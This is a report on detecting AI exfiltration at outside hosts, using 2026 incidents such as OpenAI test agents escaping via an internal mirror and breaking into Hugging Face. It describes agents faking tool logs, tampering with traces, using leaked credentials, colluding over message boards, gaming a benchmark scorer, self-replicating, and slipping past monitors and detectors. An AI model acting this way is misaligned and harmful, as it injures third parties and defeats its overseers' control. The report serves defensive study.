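# Detecting AI exfiltration at its destination: hosting providers, sign-up checks, canaries and takedowns

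## What a landing point is and who can see it

Exfiltration is the movement of data, credentials or model weights out of a computer system without permission. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. Companies mostly look for exfiltration from the inside, using egress telemetry, which records traffic leaving the network where a program runs. Whoever runs the destination has separate records of what arrives. Detection at the destination means using those records, together with traps and observers outside the sender's network, to notice a transfer that the sender missed.

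A landing point is the outside account, server or service where exfiltrated material arrives, or where a copied agent runs. The sender is an AI agent, which is a language model joined to software (the harness) that lets it run commands, read the results and work for hours without a person directing each step. A human thief normally has a server ready, or a partner who does. An agent acting alone has neither, so it has to open, borrow or break into a landing point. In the main real case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026).

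### Following one transfer

Suppose an agent finds a password in the course of a task and uploads it, in a text file, to a code-hosting site.

The upload starts as a command on the machine where the agent's code executes, which is usually not the machine that holds the model. A commenter on *But have the weights left the server*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the usual setup, in which an inference server runs the model, a scaffold server keeps the agent's loop going, and an execution server runs the agent's commands. The developer can log all three, so it can have the model's written reasoning, the command and the name of the file. No one later in the upload's path will have records this detailed. But an agent with enough control of its machine can falsify them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,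 found faked tool records in about 7% of the July transcripts they examined, where the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. All the fakes they caught were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

Next the file crosses the network boundary, where a gateway or firewall can record which machine sent it, to what address, when, and how many bytes. Most web traffic is encrypted, so unless the organisation decrypts it at the boundary, the gateway can't inspect the file or identify the account at the other end. Internet carriers beyond the gateway can see addresses and data volumes.

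A hosting provider is any company that stores files or runs programs for customers, such as a cloud service, a code host or a model hub. When the file arrives, the provider can record the account, the login method, the address the connection came from, the file's name, size and content, and every later download. It can't tell from these records whether the password belongs to someone else, whether its customer is a program, or whether the program's operator approved the upload. If the agent encrypts the file first, the provider can still see its size and date but can't read its content.

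### Why permitted destinations are a blind spot

Few AI developers can block every outside address on their networks, because agents need software packages, documentation and datasets. Developers instead permit a list of destinations, which tends to include the large hosting services where it would be easiest to leave a file. This makes egress monitoring harder than it would be on a fully blocked network, where any outbound connection would raise an alarm.

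An upload to a hosting service looks much the same at the company's network gateway whether the account belongs to the company or to a stranger, because the address is the same and the account name is encrypted. The size of a transfer is a clue only when it is large compared with the day's ordinary traffic, and a password is too small to stand out.

Relays widen the gap. Agents in OpenAI's research environment had no direct route to the internet and fetched software through an internal mirror, a program called Artifactory that contacts outside sites on their behalf. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, flaws in that mirror became the agents' main way out. Their forbidden requests therefore came from a machine meant to make outside requests. In May 2026, in an unrelated workload that had filtered web access, agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials to set up a small relay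 program on Hugging Face's application hosting, then sent a Google search through it. In a gateway's log, a request like that looks like any other connection to Hugging Face.

### What lands

Small data, model weights and a running agent leave different traces, mostly because they differ so much in size. The table lists their rough sizes and transfer times at one gigabit per second. The size of the weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one, commonly one or two.

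| Material | Approximate size | Time at 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Password or access token | under 1 KB | well under a millisecond |
| Text files that define an agent | 50 KB | under a millisecond |
| Private archive of test material | 16 MB | 0.13 seconds |
| Larger test file | 731 MB | 6 seconds |
| Weights, 9 billion parameters | 9–18 GB | 1–2½ minutes |
| Weights, 122 billion parameters | 122–244 GB | 16–33 minutes |
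| Weights of a frontier model | 1 TB or more | over 2 hours |

The two test files are real examples from July. OpenAI describes an agent encrypting the 16 MB archive, splitting it into five parts and uploading them to a public Hugging Face dataset. That is an ordinary amount of data for a model hub to receive. For files this small, the content is better evidence than the size when it is readable, since many access tokens have a fixed format that a provider can search for. Later use of a stolen credential is also better evidence, because someone has to present it to the service that issued it, and that service then has a record.

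RAND (2024) put the weights of frontier models at terabytes of storage and argued that this size makes copying easier to monitor or prevent. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* made a similar point in May 2026 about moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network. The argument is sound for a developer guarding its own best model, but much weaker for open-weight models, which anyone may download. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to break into a test server and install a working copy of a model there. In some of the successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them across, without being told to. In that case, no transfer the size of the weights leaves the first network, and the download looks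 ordinary to Hugging Face because the machine making it has no visible link to that network.

Weights also do nothing until they run on hardware. In the same experiments, a 27-billion-parameter model needed one A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, and a 122-billion-parameter model needed two of the newer H100s. Larger models can run in fewer places, and most of those places belong to companies that charge customers to use them.

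An agent can run at a landing point without bringing model weights. In what is sometimes called *personality self-replication*, the agent copies its instructions and memory and rents a model through an API, a connection to a model running on its provider's servers. *Personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, puts the text files that define an agent built on the OpenClaw framework at around 50 KB. A commenter under *But have the weights left the server* imagined the same thing happening at OpenAI, where the harness leaves without the weights and the agent keeps running on OpenAI's hardware using stolen login details.

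The transfer itself would be almost invisible, but the agent would keep calling its model for as long as it ran. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study based on 14 expert interviews, describes these calls as the most reliable place to look, because a few cloud providers serve most frontier models and every step of an agent's reasoning passes through them. That seems right for an agent that needs a frontier model, but one that can use an open-weight model can run it on a single hacked server and never call a provider. Even when the calls do pass through a provider, they are mixed in with those of every legitimate customer, and the provider may not be able to tell them apart.

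### Where it lands

Landing points fall into five kinds according to who controls them.

| Landing point | Who operates it | Who else might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Newly opened account | A hosting provider, with the agent as its customer | Firms that handle the payment or phone check at sign-up |
| Account taken over | A hosting provider, with a real person or company as its customer | That customer |
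| Open public service needing no account | The site's owner | Anyone who reads the site |
| Hacked machine | Its rightful owner, at home, in an office or in a rented cloud | The cloud or internet provider |
| Privately owned hardware | The person who bought it | Almost nobody |

Any of these can serve as a drop site or as a base. A drop site is a public or semi-public service, such as a paste site (a web page where anyone can post text) or a code repository, where an agent leaves material for later collection. A staging account is an account on an outside service that holds tools, results or stolen credentials during an operation.

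The agents in July used several kinds of landing point at once. According to OpenAI, they found a leaked login in a public archive of pasted text and used it to turn an account on a storage service, which the report doesn't name, into a staging account. They returned results through public paste services. They also took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet without a login. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) calls that machine the "control, staging, and egress base" of the whole campaign. Modal's own platform was never breached, which makes detection harder because a paying customer's container running code is normal activity.

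The agents had little need to open their own accounts because leaked logins were plentiful, but Wijk and colleagues found that some tried. In August 2026, CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* described another model that went further, creating fake identities and trying to persuade real people to approve malicious code.

Hacked machines can also be household devices. In a study for Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. An agent working with a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Copies would spread slowly this way, doubling over days, but there would be no central host to switch them off and no hosting provider to receive a complaint.

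The owner of private hardware runs the material on purpose, unlike the owner of a hacked machine. An agent without an accomplice can reach such hardware only indirectly, for example when a stranger downloads weights that the agent left in public. Bollinger and colleagues found that an agent leaves fewer externally visible traces as it moves from cloud hosting to fully local machines, so private hardware would yield the least evidence.

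### Whether an AI has copied its own weights out

As of early December 2026, no AI system is publicly known to have copied its own weights out of a developer's systems unprompted, outside a test. OpenAI says that in July its agents took credentials, private code, and test and other private data.

The LessWrong post objects that a lack of disclosure proves little, and that OpenAI should have to show that no copy is running elsewhere. Commenters answered that inference servers are separate from the machines where agents run code, that developers limit how much data can leave those servers, and that an agent crossing its own developer's network would set off more alarms than one escaping a sandbox. The separation is a good reason to think weight theft is unlikely. The point about alarms is less reassuring, because the agents did spread through OpenAI's research infrastructure on 19 July and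 gained administrator control of a cluster. By then, OpenAI had gone days without noticing the earlier escape.

Air and colleagues distinguish capability, whether a model can replicate, from propensity, whether it tries to without being told. For propensity, they cite earlier experiments in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. Their own experiments measure capability. The 27-billion-parameter model produced a working copy of itself in 16 of 48 attempts, not counting runs where it refused. In one demonstration, it passed through three hacked machines, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours 41 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81% of attempts, but it copied another model's weights because its own were out of reach behind an API. The targets were easy to attack, each with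 a single flaw and no other defences.

In October, Zhou and Freeman reported that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from end to end in simplified tests that left out some security steps (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026). They expected small models to match that by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its past pace. So basic ability is no longer the obstacle for open-weight models. A frontier model would first have to get access to its own weights, and no public test has shown one doing that against a developer's real defences.

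### Defences and how to measure them

Four defences work at the destination.

- **Abuse detection:** hosting providers search their own systems for accounts and programs that behave like an intruder's.
- **Know-your-customer (KYC) checks:** a provider verifies who a customer is before or during service, which makes new accounts harder for an agent to open.
- **Canaries and public watching:** defenders plant credentials, files or addresses that have no legitimate use, so that any contact raises an alarm, and researchers watch the public sites where stolen material tends to appear.
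- **Takedowns:** a provider removes or disables an account, file, server or domain after a report or its own finding.

Coverage is the share of possible landing points where someone is able and willing to notice exfiltration. It depends heavily on whether one counts by traffic or by number of landing points, because a few large providers may receive most of the traffic while household devices and private machines make up most of the landing points. Coverage does not measure how often exfiltration is detected, since a provider can watch for it and still miss it.

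Precision is the share of alarms that are true. It depends on the base rate, which is the share of all accounts or events that are of the kind being sought. When the base rate is very low, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

Time to detection is the time between the material's arrival and the moment someone who can act learns of it, so an alarm that nobody reads does not count as detection. The speed required depends on what is being copied. An alarm after one hour could still interrupt the transfer of a terabyte of weights over a gigabit line. It would be far too late to stop someone from copying a password, but the password's owner might still have time to change it.

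## Who noticed first in the incidents of 2026

Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 intrusion about six days before an alert from OpenAI's own monitoring led OpenAI to it. However, OpenAI staff had seen agents breaking the rules inside the company's network well before that, and had investigated twice. Because both companies later published dated accounts, the incident is an unusually good test of which side sees an escaped agent.

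The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards for the test to measure the most its models could do. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a more persistent research model, which OpenAI never planned to release, did most of the damage. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Inside OpenAI | Outside OpenAI |
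|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Alert about network scanning; staff let the test continue | |
| 5 July | Second alert; staff find that agents control Artifactory, the internal software mirror, and take it offline | |
| 7 July | Cyber tests restart | |
| 8 July | Agents get past the network controls | Agents load a public bug-tracking page |
| 9 July | | Agents take over a customer's program on Modal and start storing files in a staging account |
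| 10 July | | Agents find 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset |
| 11–13 July | | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown AI agent |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is affected | |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual account activity; staff start shutting the test down | |
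| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies compare evidence and make the link |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | |

### Early alerts inside OpenAI

The earliest human sighting that OpenAI reports was around 26 May, when one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Agents had built the board from files they left for one another in Artifactory, starting on 12 May with a request for a missing data file. OpenAI does not say what the team did next.

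On 27 June a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which machines respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. This looks like OpenAI's best missed chance, because the responders understood the behaviour correctly but decided that it didn't require stopping the run. OpenAI has since begun writing rules on what behaviour staff must escalate.

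The alert of 5 July came after heavy agent traffic had taken Artifactory down the night before. Responders found an unauthorised user account and plug-ins able to run commands, which meant somebody had administrator control. They took the system offline, cancelled the agents' logins, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. The software repair was thorough, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents still had a strong reason to cheat when the tests restarted on 7 July, and within about a day they had found another flaw in Artifactory and a way out.

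OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also says the monitor it now runs on models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is believable because the agents were explicit about their plans, but OpenAI was testing its own tool on an incident it already understood.

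### From the escape to the link

On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent got around them through Artifactory. OpenAI reports no alert from this or from the agents' other outside requests. Its next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents loaded their first outside page.

A later attack on OpenAI itself triggered that alert. A different internal model had found keys that the earlier agents left in Artifactory's storage, and it used them to regain administrator access and spread through OpenAI's research systems. The security tool flagged unusual account activity there, and nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring never caught the exfiltration of 11 to 13 July. Staff found it by investigating the later attack.

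Hugging Face's first known leak came at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, when one of its production machines returned secrets to an agent. The agents ran their first commands there that afternoon. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the following Thursday, its AI-assisted alert system connected several signals and exposed the intrusion "earlier this week". The log of the agents' actions that Hugging Face later recovered ends at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July. If that is roughly when Hugging Face cut the agents off, it did so about two and a half days after the first leak. By then the agents had downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

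Hugging Face could tell from the thousands of actions coming out of many short-lived environments that the intruder was an AI system, but it couldn't tell whose system it was. In its disclosure, the company left open whether the agents ran on a commercial model with its safeguards broken or on an open-weight model.

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the attack. Three days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

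If Hugging Face had not detected the break-in itself, it would probably have first heard of it from OpenAI on 20 July, a week after it ended. Hugging Face would still have had detailed evidence of an AI intrusion without OpenAI's investigation, but it would not have known where the AI came from, and the agents' developer might have kept running the test.

### The size of the operation

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) counts about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 groups, between 9 and 13 July. Activity peaked at 7,677 actions on 11 July, the day the agents broke in, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

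According to Hugging Face's account on Schneier on Security, its responders got these numbers by retrieving logs from the machine on Modal that the agents were using as a base and matching them with records from Hugging Face's own platform. They used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to decode most of the encrypted commands. The total therefore covers only what responders could recover, mostly from that one machine, and the agents surely did more.

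Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the 17,600 actions failed. The agents also sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the action. Failed attempts still leave records, so a swarm that tries thousands of actions gives a defender more to notice than a careful human intruder would. The defender also has far more to read, and Hugging Face named the volume of evidence as one of the difficulties.

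Wijk and colleagues worked from OpenAI's side, so they could count agents as well as actions. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They found that of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was accelerating, over 90% joined in quickly.

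Hugging Face could see none of that, and its July timeline describes the intruder as a single agent. Hundreds of agents sharing one relay look much like one busy attacker. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. But Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted clues about how the automatic scorer worked, because many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. Hugging Face's records were good evidence of what the agents did to its systems, but not of their number or motives.

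### What the outside services could have seen

Hugging Face was one of at least nine kinds of outside service that the agents used. The last column of this table is inferred from the activity that OpenAI and outside researchers describe.

| Service | What the agents used it for | What its operator could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Break-in target; its public datasets also carried commands and stolen data | Users' access tokens in use from unfamiliar places; its own machines fetching the same file every five seconds; a strange machine joining its private network |
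| Modal | Base and relay, inside a customer's program | A customer's program running commands and contacting many outside sites |
| Storage service that OpenAI doesn't name | Staging account, 9–13 July | New files on an existing customer's account, opened with a login that had already leaked in public |
| Paste services and webhooks (addresses that accept automated messages) | Returning results | Automated posts |
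| Link shorteners | Holding fragments of code | Huge numbers of new links in a few days |
| Web-testing and screenshot services | Relaying requests | Very long web addresses, again and again |
| Tunnelling services | Forwarding traffic | Short connections, with their times and volumes |
| Companies whose API keys had leaked | Answering queries | A real customer's key in use from a new address |
| Public bug tracker | Reading a page | A page view |

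Of these operators, OpenAI's report credits only Hugging Face with raising an alarm. Hugging Face was also the only outside company whose own production systems the agents broke into. It attributes its detection to linked security signals and doesn't mention the stolen files in its public datasets as a trigger. As far as the published record shows, Hugging Face noticed as a victim of the break-in, and hosting the stolen files played no known part.

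The other services had much less evidence to work from. On Modal and the storage service, the activity appeared under existing customers' names. The link shorteners' clue was the volume of links. The agents created almost a million, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. Those links were still public when outside researchers came across them in September.

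OpenAI also doesn't mention any reaction from Hugging Face to the relay programs that agents set up there on 26 May. Nobody was attacking Hugging Face's production systems that day, and there was little traffic.

### What METR and Redwood could examine

Most of the independent evidence about the July agents comes from Wijk and colleagues. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them the messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning.

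OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July onwards. The earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes were all out of scope. They didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out and didn't check its claims. Their work confirms what the agents were doing while OpenAI's alarms weren't going off, but it doesn't test OpenAI's explanation of which alerts staff received or why they let the June run continue. On those points, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own account, although it is detailed and often unflattering to the company.

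The work had other limits. There was so much material that the three investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they say those agents were often unreliable. The data left out a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free model access. They also say they didn't want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices, but they stand by the findings.

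### Other incidents of 2026

The table below compares the July break-in with other cases in which agents acted on outside systems without permission. Cells are empty where the answer is unclear from the published accounts used here.

| Incident | Who noticed first | How | How long after it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents posting on a German wiki, from 24 May | A moderator of the wiki | Saw what looked like spam | 9 days |
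| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Automated analysis of security signals | About 2½ days |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishing a malicious package on PyPI | PyPI | Automated security system | About 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.7 breaking into a company | Anthropic | Review of transcripts, 24 July | |
| Internal Anthropic model breaking into a company | Anthropic | Review of transcripts, 24 July | |
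| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January | Anthropic | Further review of transcripts, August | About 7 months |
| Meta model reaching an outside organisation | | | |
| Google's Gemini entering three companies | | | |
| Agents in a UK AI Security Institute study | The institute | Its own test runs | |
| A security researcher's agent at WorkOS, October | A WorkOS employee | Unusually heavy use of a connected system | 5 days |

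In two of these cases, a host noticed before the agents' developer or any company they had set out to break into. One host was a small volunteer-run wiki where, according to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, agents on a web-search task left about 18,000 posts to share answers. Willison (2026) gives the dates in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. A moderator spotted the posts on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. Two weeks later the agents came back and made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed someone deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last flurry at the start of July.

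Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, points out that visitors from OpenAI addresses came to the wiki just before the activity stopped, and concludes that OpenAI knew about the activity before the Hugging Face break-in. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. If the conclusion is right, the moderator saw the posts, without knowing what they were, at least two weeks before anyone at OpenAI acted on them. OpenAI said nothing publicly until the researchers published in September, and it had left the case out of METR and Redwood's scope.

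The other host was PyPI, the public registry where most Python software is published. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5, in a test that should have had no internet access, opened an account there and uploaded a malicious package. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. This was the fastest detection in the table, but 15 machines had already installed the package. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that machine to get further into the company's systems.

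PyPI and the wiki treated what they found as ordinary malware or spam and removed it. The removals did not alert the developer whose agent was responsible. Anthropic learned of the package only in late July, when it searched its own records.

Anthropic began searching its old transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure and because of it. By the next day it had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's production data.

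In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed because it left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They would have caught the other main incidents but missed the one at PyPI, because Claude's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion. Claude's explanations couldn't mislead PyPI's scanner, which had no access to its reasoning.

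WorkOS, which sells login software to other companies, detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the agent first accessed an internal sales tool on 25 October. Its quiet access over the next five days went unnoticed. On 30 October it copied customer records in bulk, and after the copying had ended, an employee noticed unusually high use of a connected system. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 2 November, reported that the attacker had used an AI-assisted hacking framework, but the company did not yet know who the attacker was. It found out only when a security researcher came forward to explain that an agent had escaped during a benchmark test. An outside forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence with WorkOS's logs.

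Less is public about the remaining cases. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) lists Meta among the developers whose agents got out of a test and reached a real organisation. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

Cross also cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). In Anthropic's first search, 6 of 141,006 runs ended in a break-in. The two rates measure different things because Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, while the institute counted any unauthorised action online.

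### Reading a selected sample

This table includes only incidents that someone noticed and published. The missing cases are likely to be those that were detected most slowly or not at all, so the typical delay is probably longer than the table suggests. Recent months also look better than they should. No one found the January incident until August, and similar incidents from the autumn may still be undetected in transcripts.

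The sample is also skewed towards one kind of sender. In the incidents whose origin is public, the agents came from a developer's tests or training, or from a researcher's benchmark. Those senders kept records and most eventually came forward, but a criminal running the same software would do neither.

Most of these agents also made little effort to hide from outsiders. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. OpenAI's agents tampered with logs and tried to delete traces, but OpenAI found little sign that they meant to fool human reviewers. An agent that tried to avoid detection would presumably go unnoticed for longer than five days at a company like WorkOS, where only the bulk copying led to discovery.

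For these reasons, the table can't give a detection rate for either side. Even the institute's 10 in 122 measures how often agents misbehave, not how often anyone outside notices. Individual cases still show what can happen. A leading developer that had already received several alerts missed an escape for more than eleven days. A host caught a malicious upload within an hour, with no help from the sender. Companies that Claude had broken into noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

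Nearly all of these incidents are intrusions, and in none of them is an agent known to have stolen model weights, so Hugging Face's success is limited evidence about detecting weight theft. Hugging Face and WorkOS noticed because agents were attacking their systems or pulling large amounts of data out of them. A provider that receives stolen weights would see only a customer uploading a large file. The closest parallels from July are the staging account and the public datasets that held other people's data, and there is no public sign that anyone running those services raised an alarm over what was stored there.

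## How hosting providers detect abuse on their own systems

Hosting providers already search their systems for abuse, because abuse costs them money. Criminals open accounts with stolen cards, mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines, send spam and spread malware. To catch them, a provider collects signals from every account and uses software to turn these into scores or alerts. Staff review the most serious, and the provider decides what to do about the account. A provider would have to find an AI agent's stolen files, or a running copy of the agent, in much the same way.

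### Metadata and content

Most of the signals are metadata, which record who did something, when, from where and how much, but not the material itself.

| Signal | What the provider records | What might look wrong | Does anyone need to read content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Payment method, spending, unpaid bills | A new account that spends heavily within hours | No |
| Compute use | Type of processor, hours of use, power | A quiet account that starts running graphics processors day and night | No |
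| Network flows | Addresses, times, volumes | A program contacting many sites for the first time | No |
| API calls | The function, the key, the caller's address | An old key in use from a new place | No |
| Uploads | File names, sizes, times | Many files of equal size in quick succession | Only to learn what is in them |
| Outside complaints | The complaint and its sender | A report of malware or stolen data | Usually |

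*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates billing and compute records as usable today, since cloud providers already keep them to charge customers, improve their services and catch fraud. The main gap is that each provider sees only its own customers' activity. If an agent stores files with one company and runs programs at another, neither has records of both.

Providers rarely publish how well their detectors work. Ansari cites one of the few available figures, for classifiers that distinguish AI training from other computing. They were 95% accurate across ten model designs, using measurements such as power draw, network traffic and the load on each processor. Nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work, and their accuracy falls when a customer spreads the work over several providers.

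That figure is also for detecting training, and a copied agent doesn't need to train anything. It runs a finished model, as many ordinary customers do, so even a perfect training detector would miss it.

Tools that detect heavy computing use are good for finding large developers, but an escaped agent would be a small customer. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day during training, according to Ansari, which is an average of 150 kW. Two H100 processors, enough to run a 122-billion-parameter model, draw about 1.4 kW at most. Ansari also describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's processor-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at data or code. The EU's AI Act puts its threshold for the most capable models at 10^25 training operations. Two H100s, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about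 400 years to reach it.

Cryptomining is closer in scale, since a miner can profit from a single hacked account. Miners are fairly easy to recognise because they tend to run processors at full load for days and contact a limited set of mining services. An agent that rents its model from elsewhere, however, can work from a small, mostly idle machine, and it connects to the same model providers that legitimate agents use.

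The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed trusted what an agent produces more than its timing. The study rates continuous activity at an inhuman pace as weak evidence because it is easy to imitate. It is even weaker evidence on a cloud, where most customers' programs run around the clock anyway. The experts preferred to look for an agent doing far more than its task requires, or one applying the skill of a government hacking team to a trivial goal. A host would have to read commands or files to judge either sign, and its contracts and the law limit when it may do that.

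Software can automatically scan files for passwords or known malware without any employee reading them, but it cannot inspect encrypted files and can miss unfamiliar malware. In May, researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found a Hugging Face repository that imitated an OpenAI project and installed password-stealing software. According to Claw Times, it had reached the top of the site's trending list and had 244,000 downloads before its removal. Outside reports are therefore useful even to a host that scans what it stores.

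### Scores, reviewers and base rates

When few accounts are bad, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts hold stolen data or run an escaped agent, and its detector flags 90% of the bad accounts and 0.1% of the good ones. It will flag 9 bad accounts and about 1,000 good ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is just under 0.9%.

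At ten minutes an alarm, one reviewer would need 168 hours, or more than four working weeks, to get through them. A detector that caught all ten bad accounts would hardly help, since precision would rise only to 1.0%. Reducing false alarms makes much more difference:

| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 0.1% of good accounts | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Flags 0.01% of good accounts | 9 | 100 | 8% |
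| Flags 0.001% of good accounts | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Flags 0.1%, followed by a second check that keeps 90% of bad accounts and 1% of good ones | 8 | 10 | 45% |

The last row shows why providers combine signals. That row is accurate only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is an optimistic assumption. For example, a legitimate company's move of its backups to a new office could trigger both an alarm for an unfamiliar address and one for a burst of uploads.

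The figure of ten bad accounts is invented, and nobody knows the real one. If there were 1,000, the original detector's precision would be 47%. This is one reason methods that work for spam, which is common, could fail for escaped agents, which are presumably rare.

False alarms matter less when the response is mild, so a provider can ask a customer to confirm a login, or slow down an account, on fairly weak evidence. Suspending an account needs stronger evidence, because a false alarm may stop a real business from working. The reviewer's job is largely to decide which response the evidence justifies and whether the customer is the intruder or the intruder's victim.

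Deleting everything immediately can destroy useful evidence. OpenAI preserved files from the agents' staging account before removing them from public view. The files included Hugging Face credentials, which helped link OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's.

### Accounts that belong to someone else

The July agents worked largely from accounts and programs that belonged to other people. A hijacked account is hard to catch from billing or identity records, because the customer is real and has been paying for years. The provider has to notice a change in how someone uses the account.

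The closest established crime to AI exfiltration is "LLMjacking", in which attackers use stolen cloud credentials to run language models at the victim's expense. Red Canary's *Cloud Service Hijacking*, a guide for companies that use the cloud, describes the usual sequence. The attacker checks which models are available, requests access if necessary, and then sends prompts. Some attackers resell the access and spread it over several stolen accounts, so that losing one doesn't cut off their customers.

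An agent that had escaped without its weights could do the same thing to keep running. OpenAI's agents did part of this in July, when they queried outside services with other people's leaked API keys.

If a company doesn't use AI models, any call to one is suspicious, and Red Canary expects few false alarms. If the company does use them, defenders have to compare the type of login, the calling software and other details with the company's normal use. Red Canary calls this anomaly detection "incredibly difficult in practice" and gives no detection rates.

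Attackers prefer long-lived keys, which work until somebody cancels them, to credentials that expire within hours. Amazon's cloud marks the two differently in its logs, so a defender can tell which kind a caller used without reading any prompts.

Cloud providers usually log administrative actions automatically, but customers have to switch on more detailed records of use, which can be expensive. Recording prompts is a separate choice. It would show what an intruder was asking the model to do, but it would also capture legitimate users' private requests.

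Most of this advice is for the customer, but the provider can also compare accounts, which no customer can do. One outside address using the keys of five unrelated companies is much stronger evidence of abuse than one company's key being used from a new location.

A provider can also search public sites for credentials it has issued. In May, OpenAI's agents found six working Hugging Face tokens exposed on the internet, and in July they found 14 more in a public dataset on Hugging Face. When a host finds a string that matches its token format, it can check the string against its account records, which removes almost all false alarms, and cancel the token before anyone else uses it.

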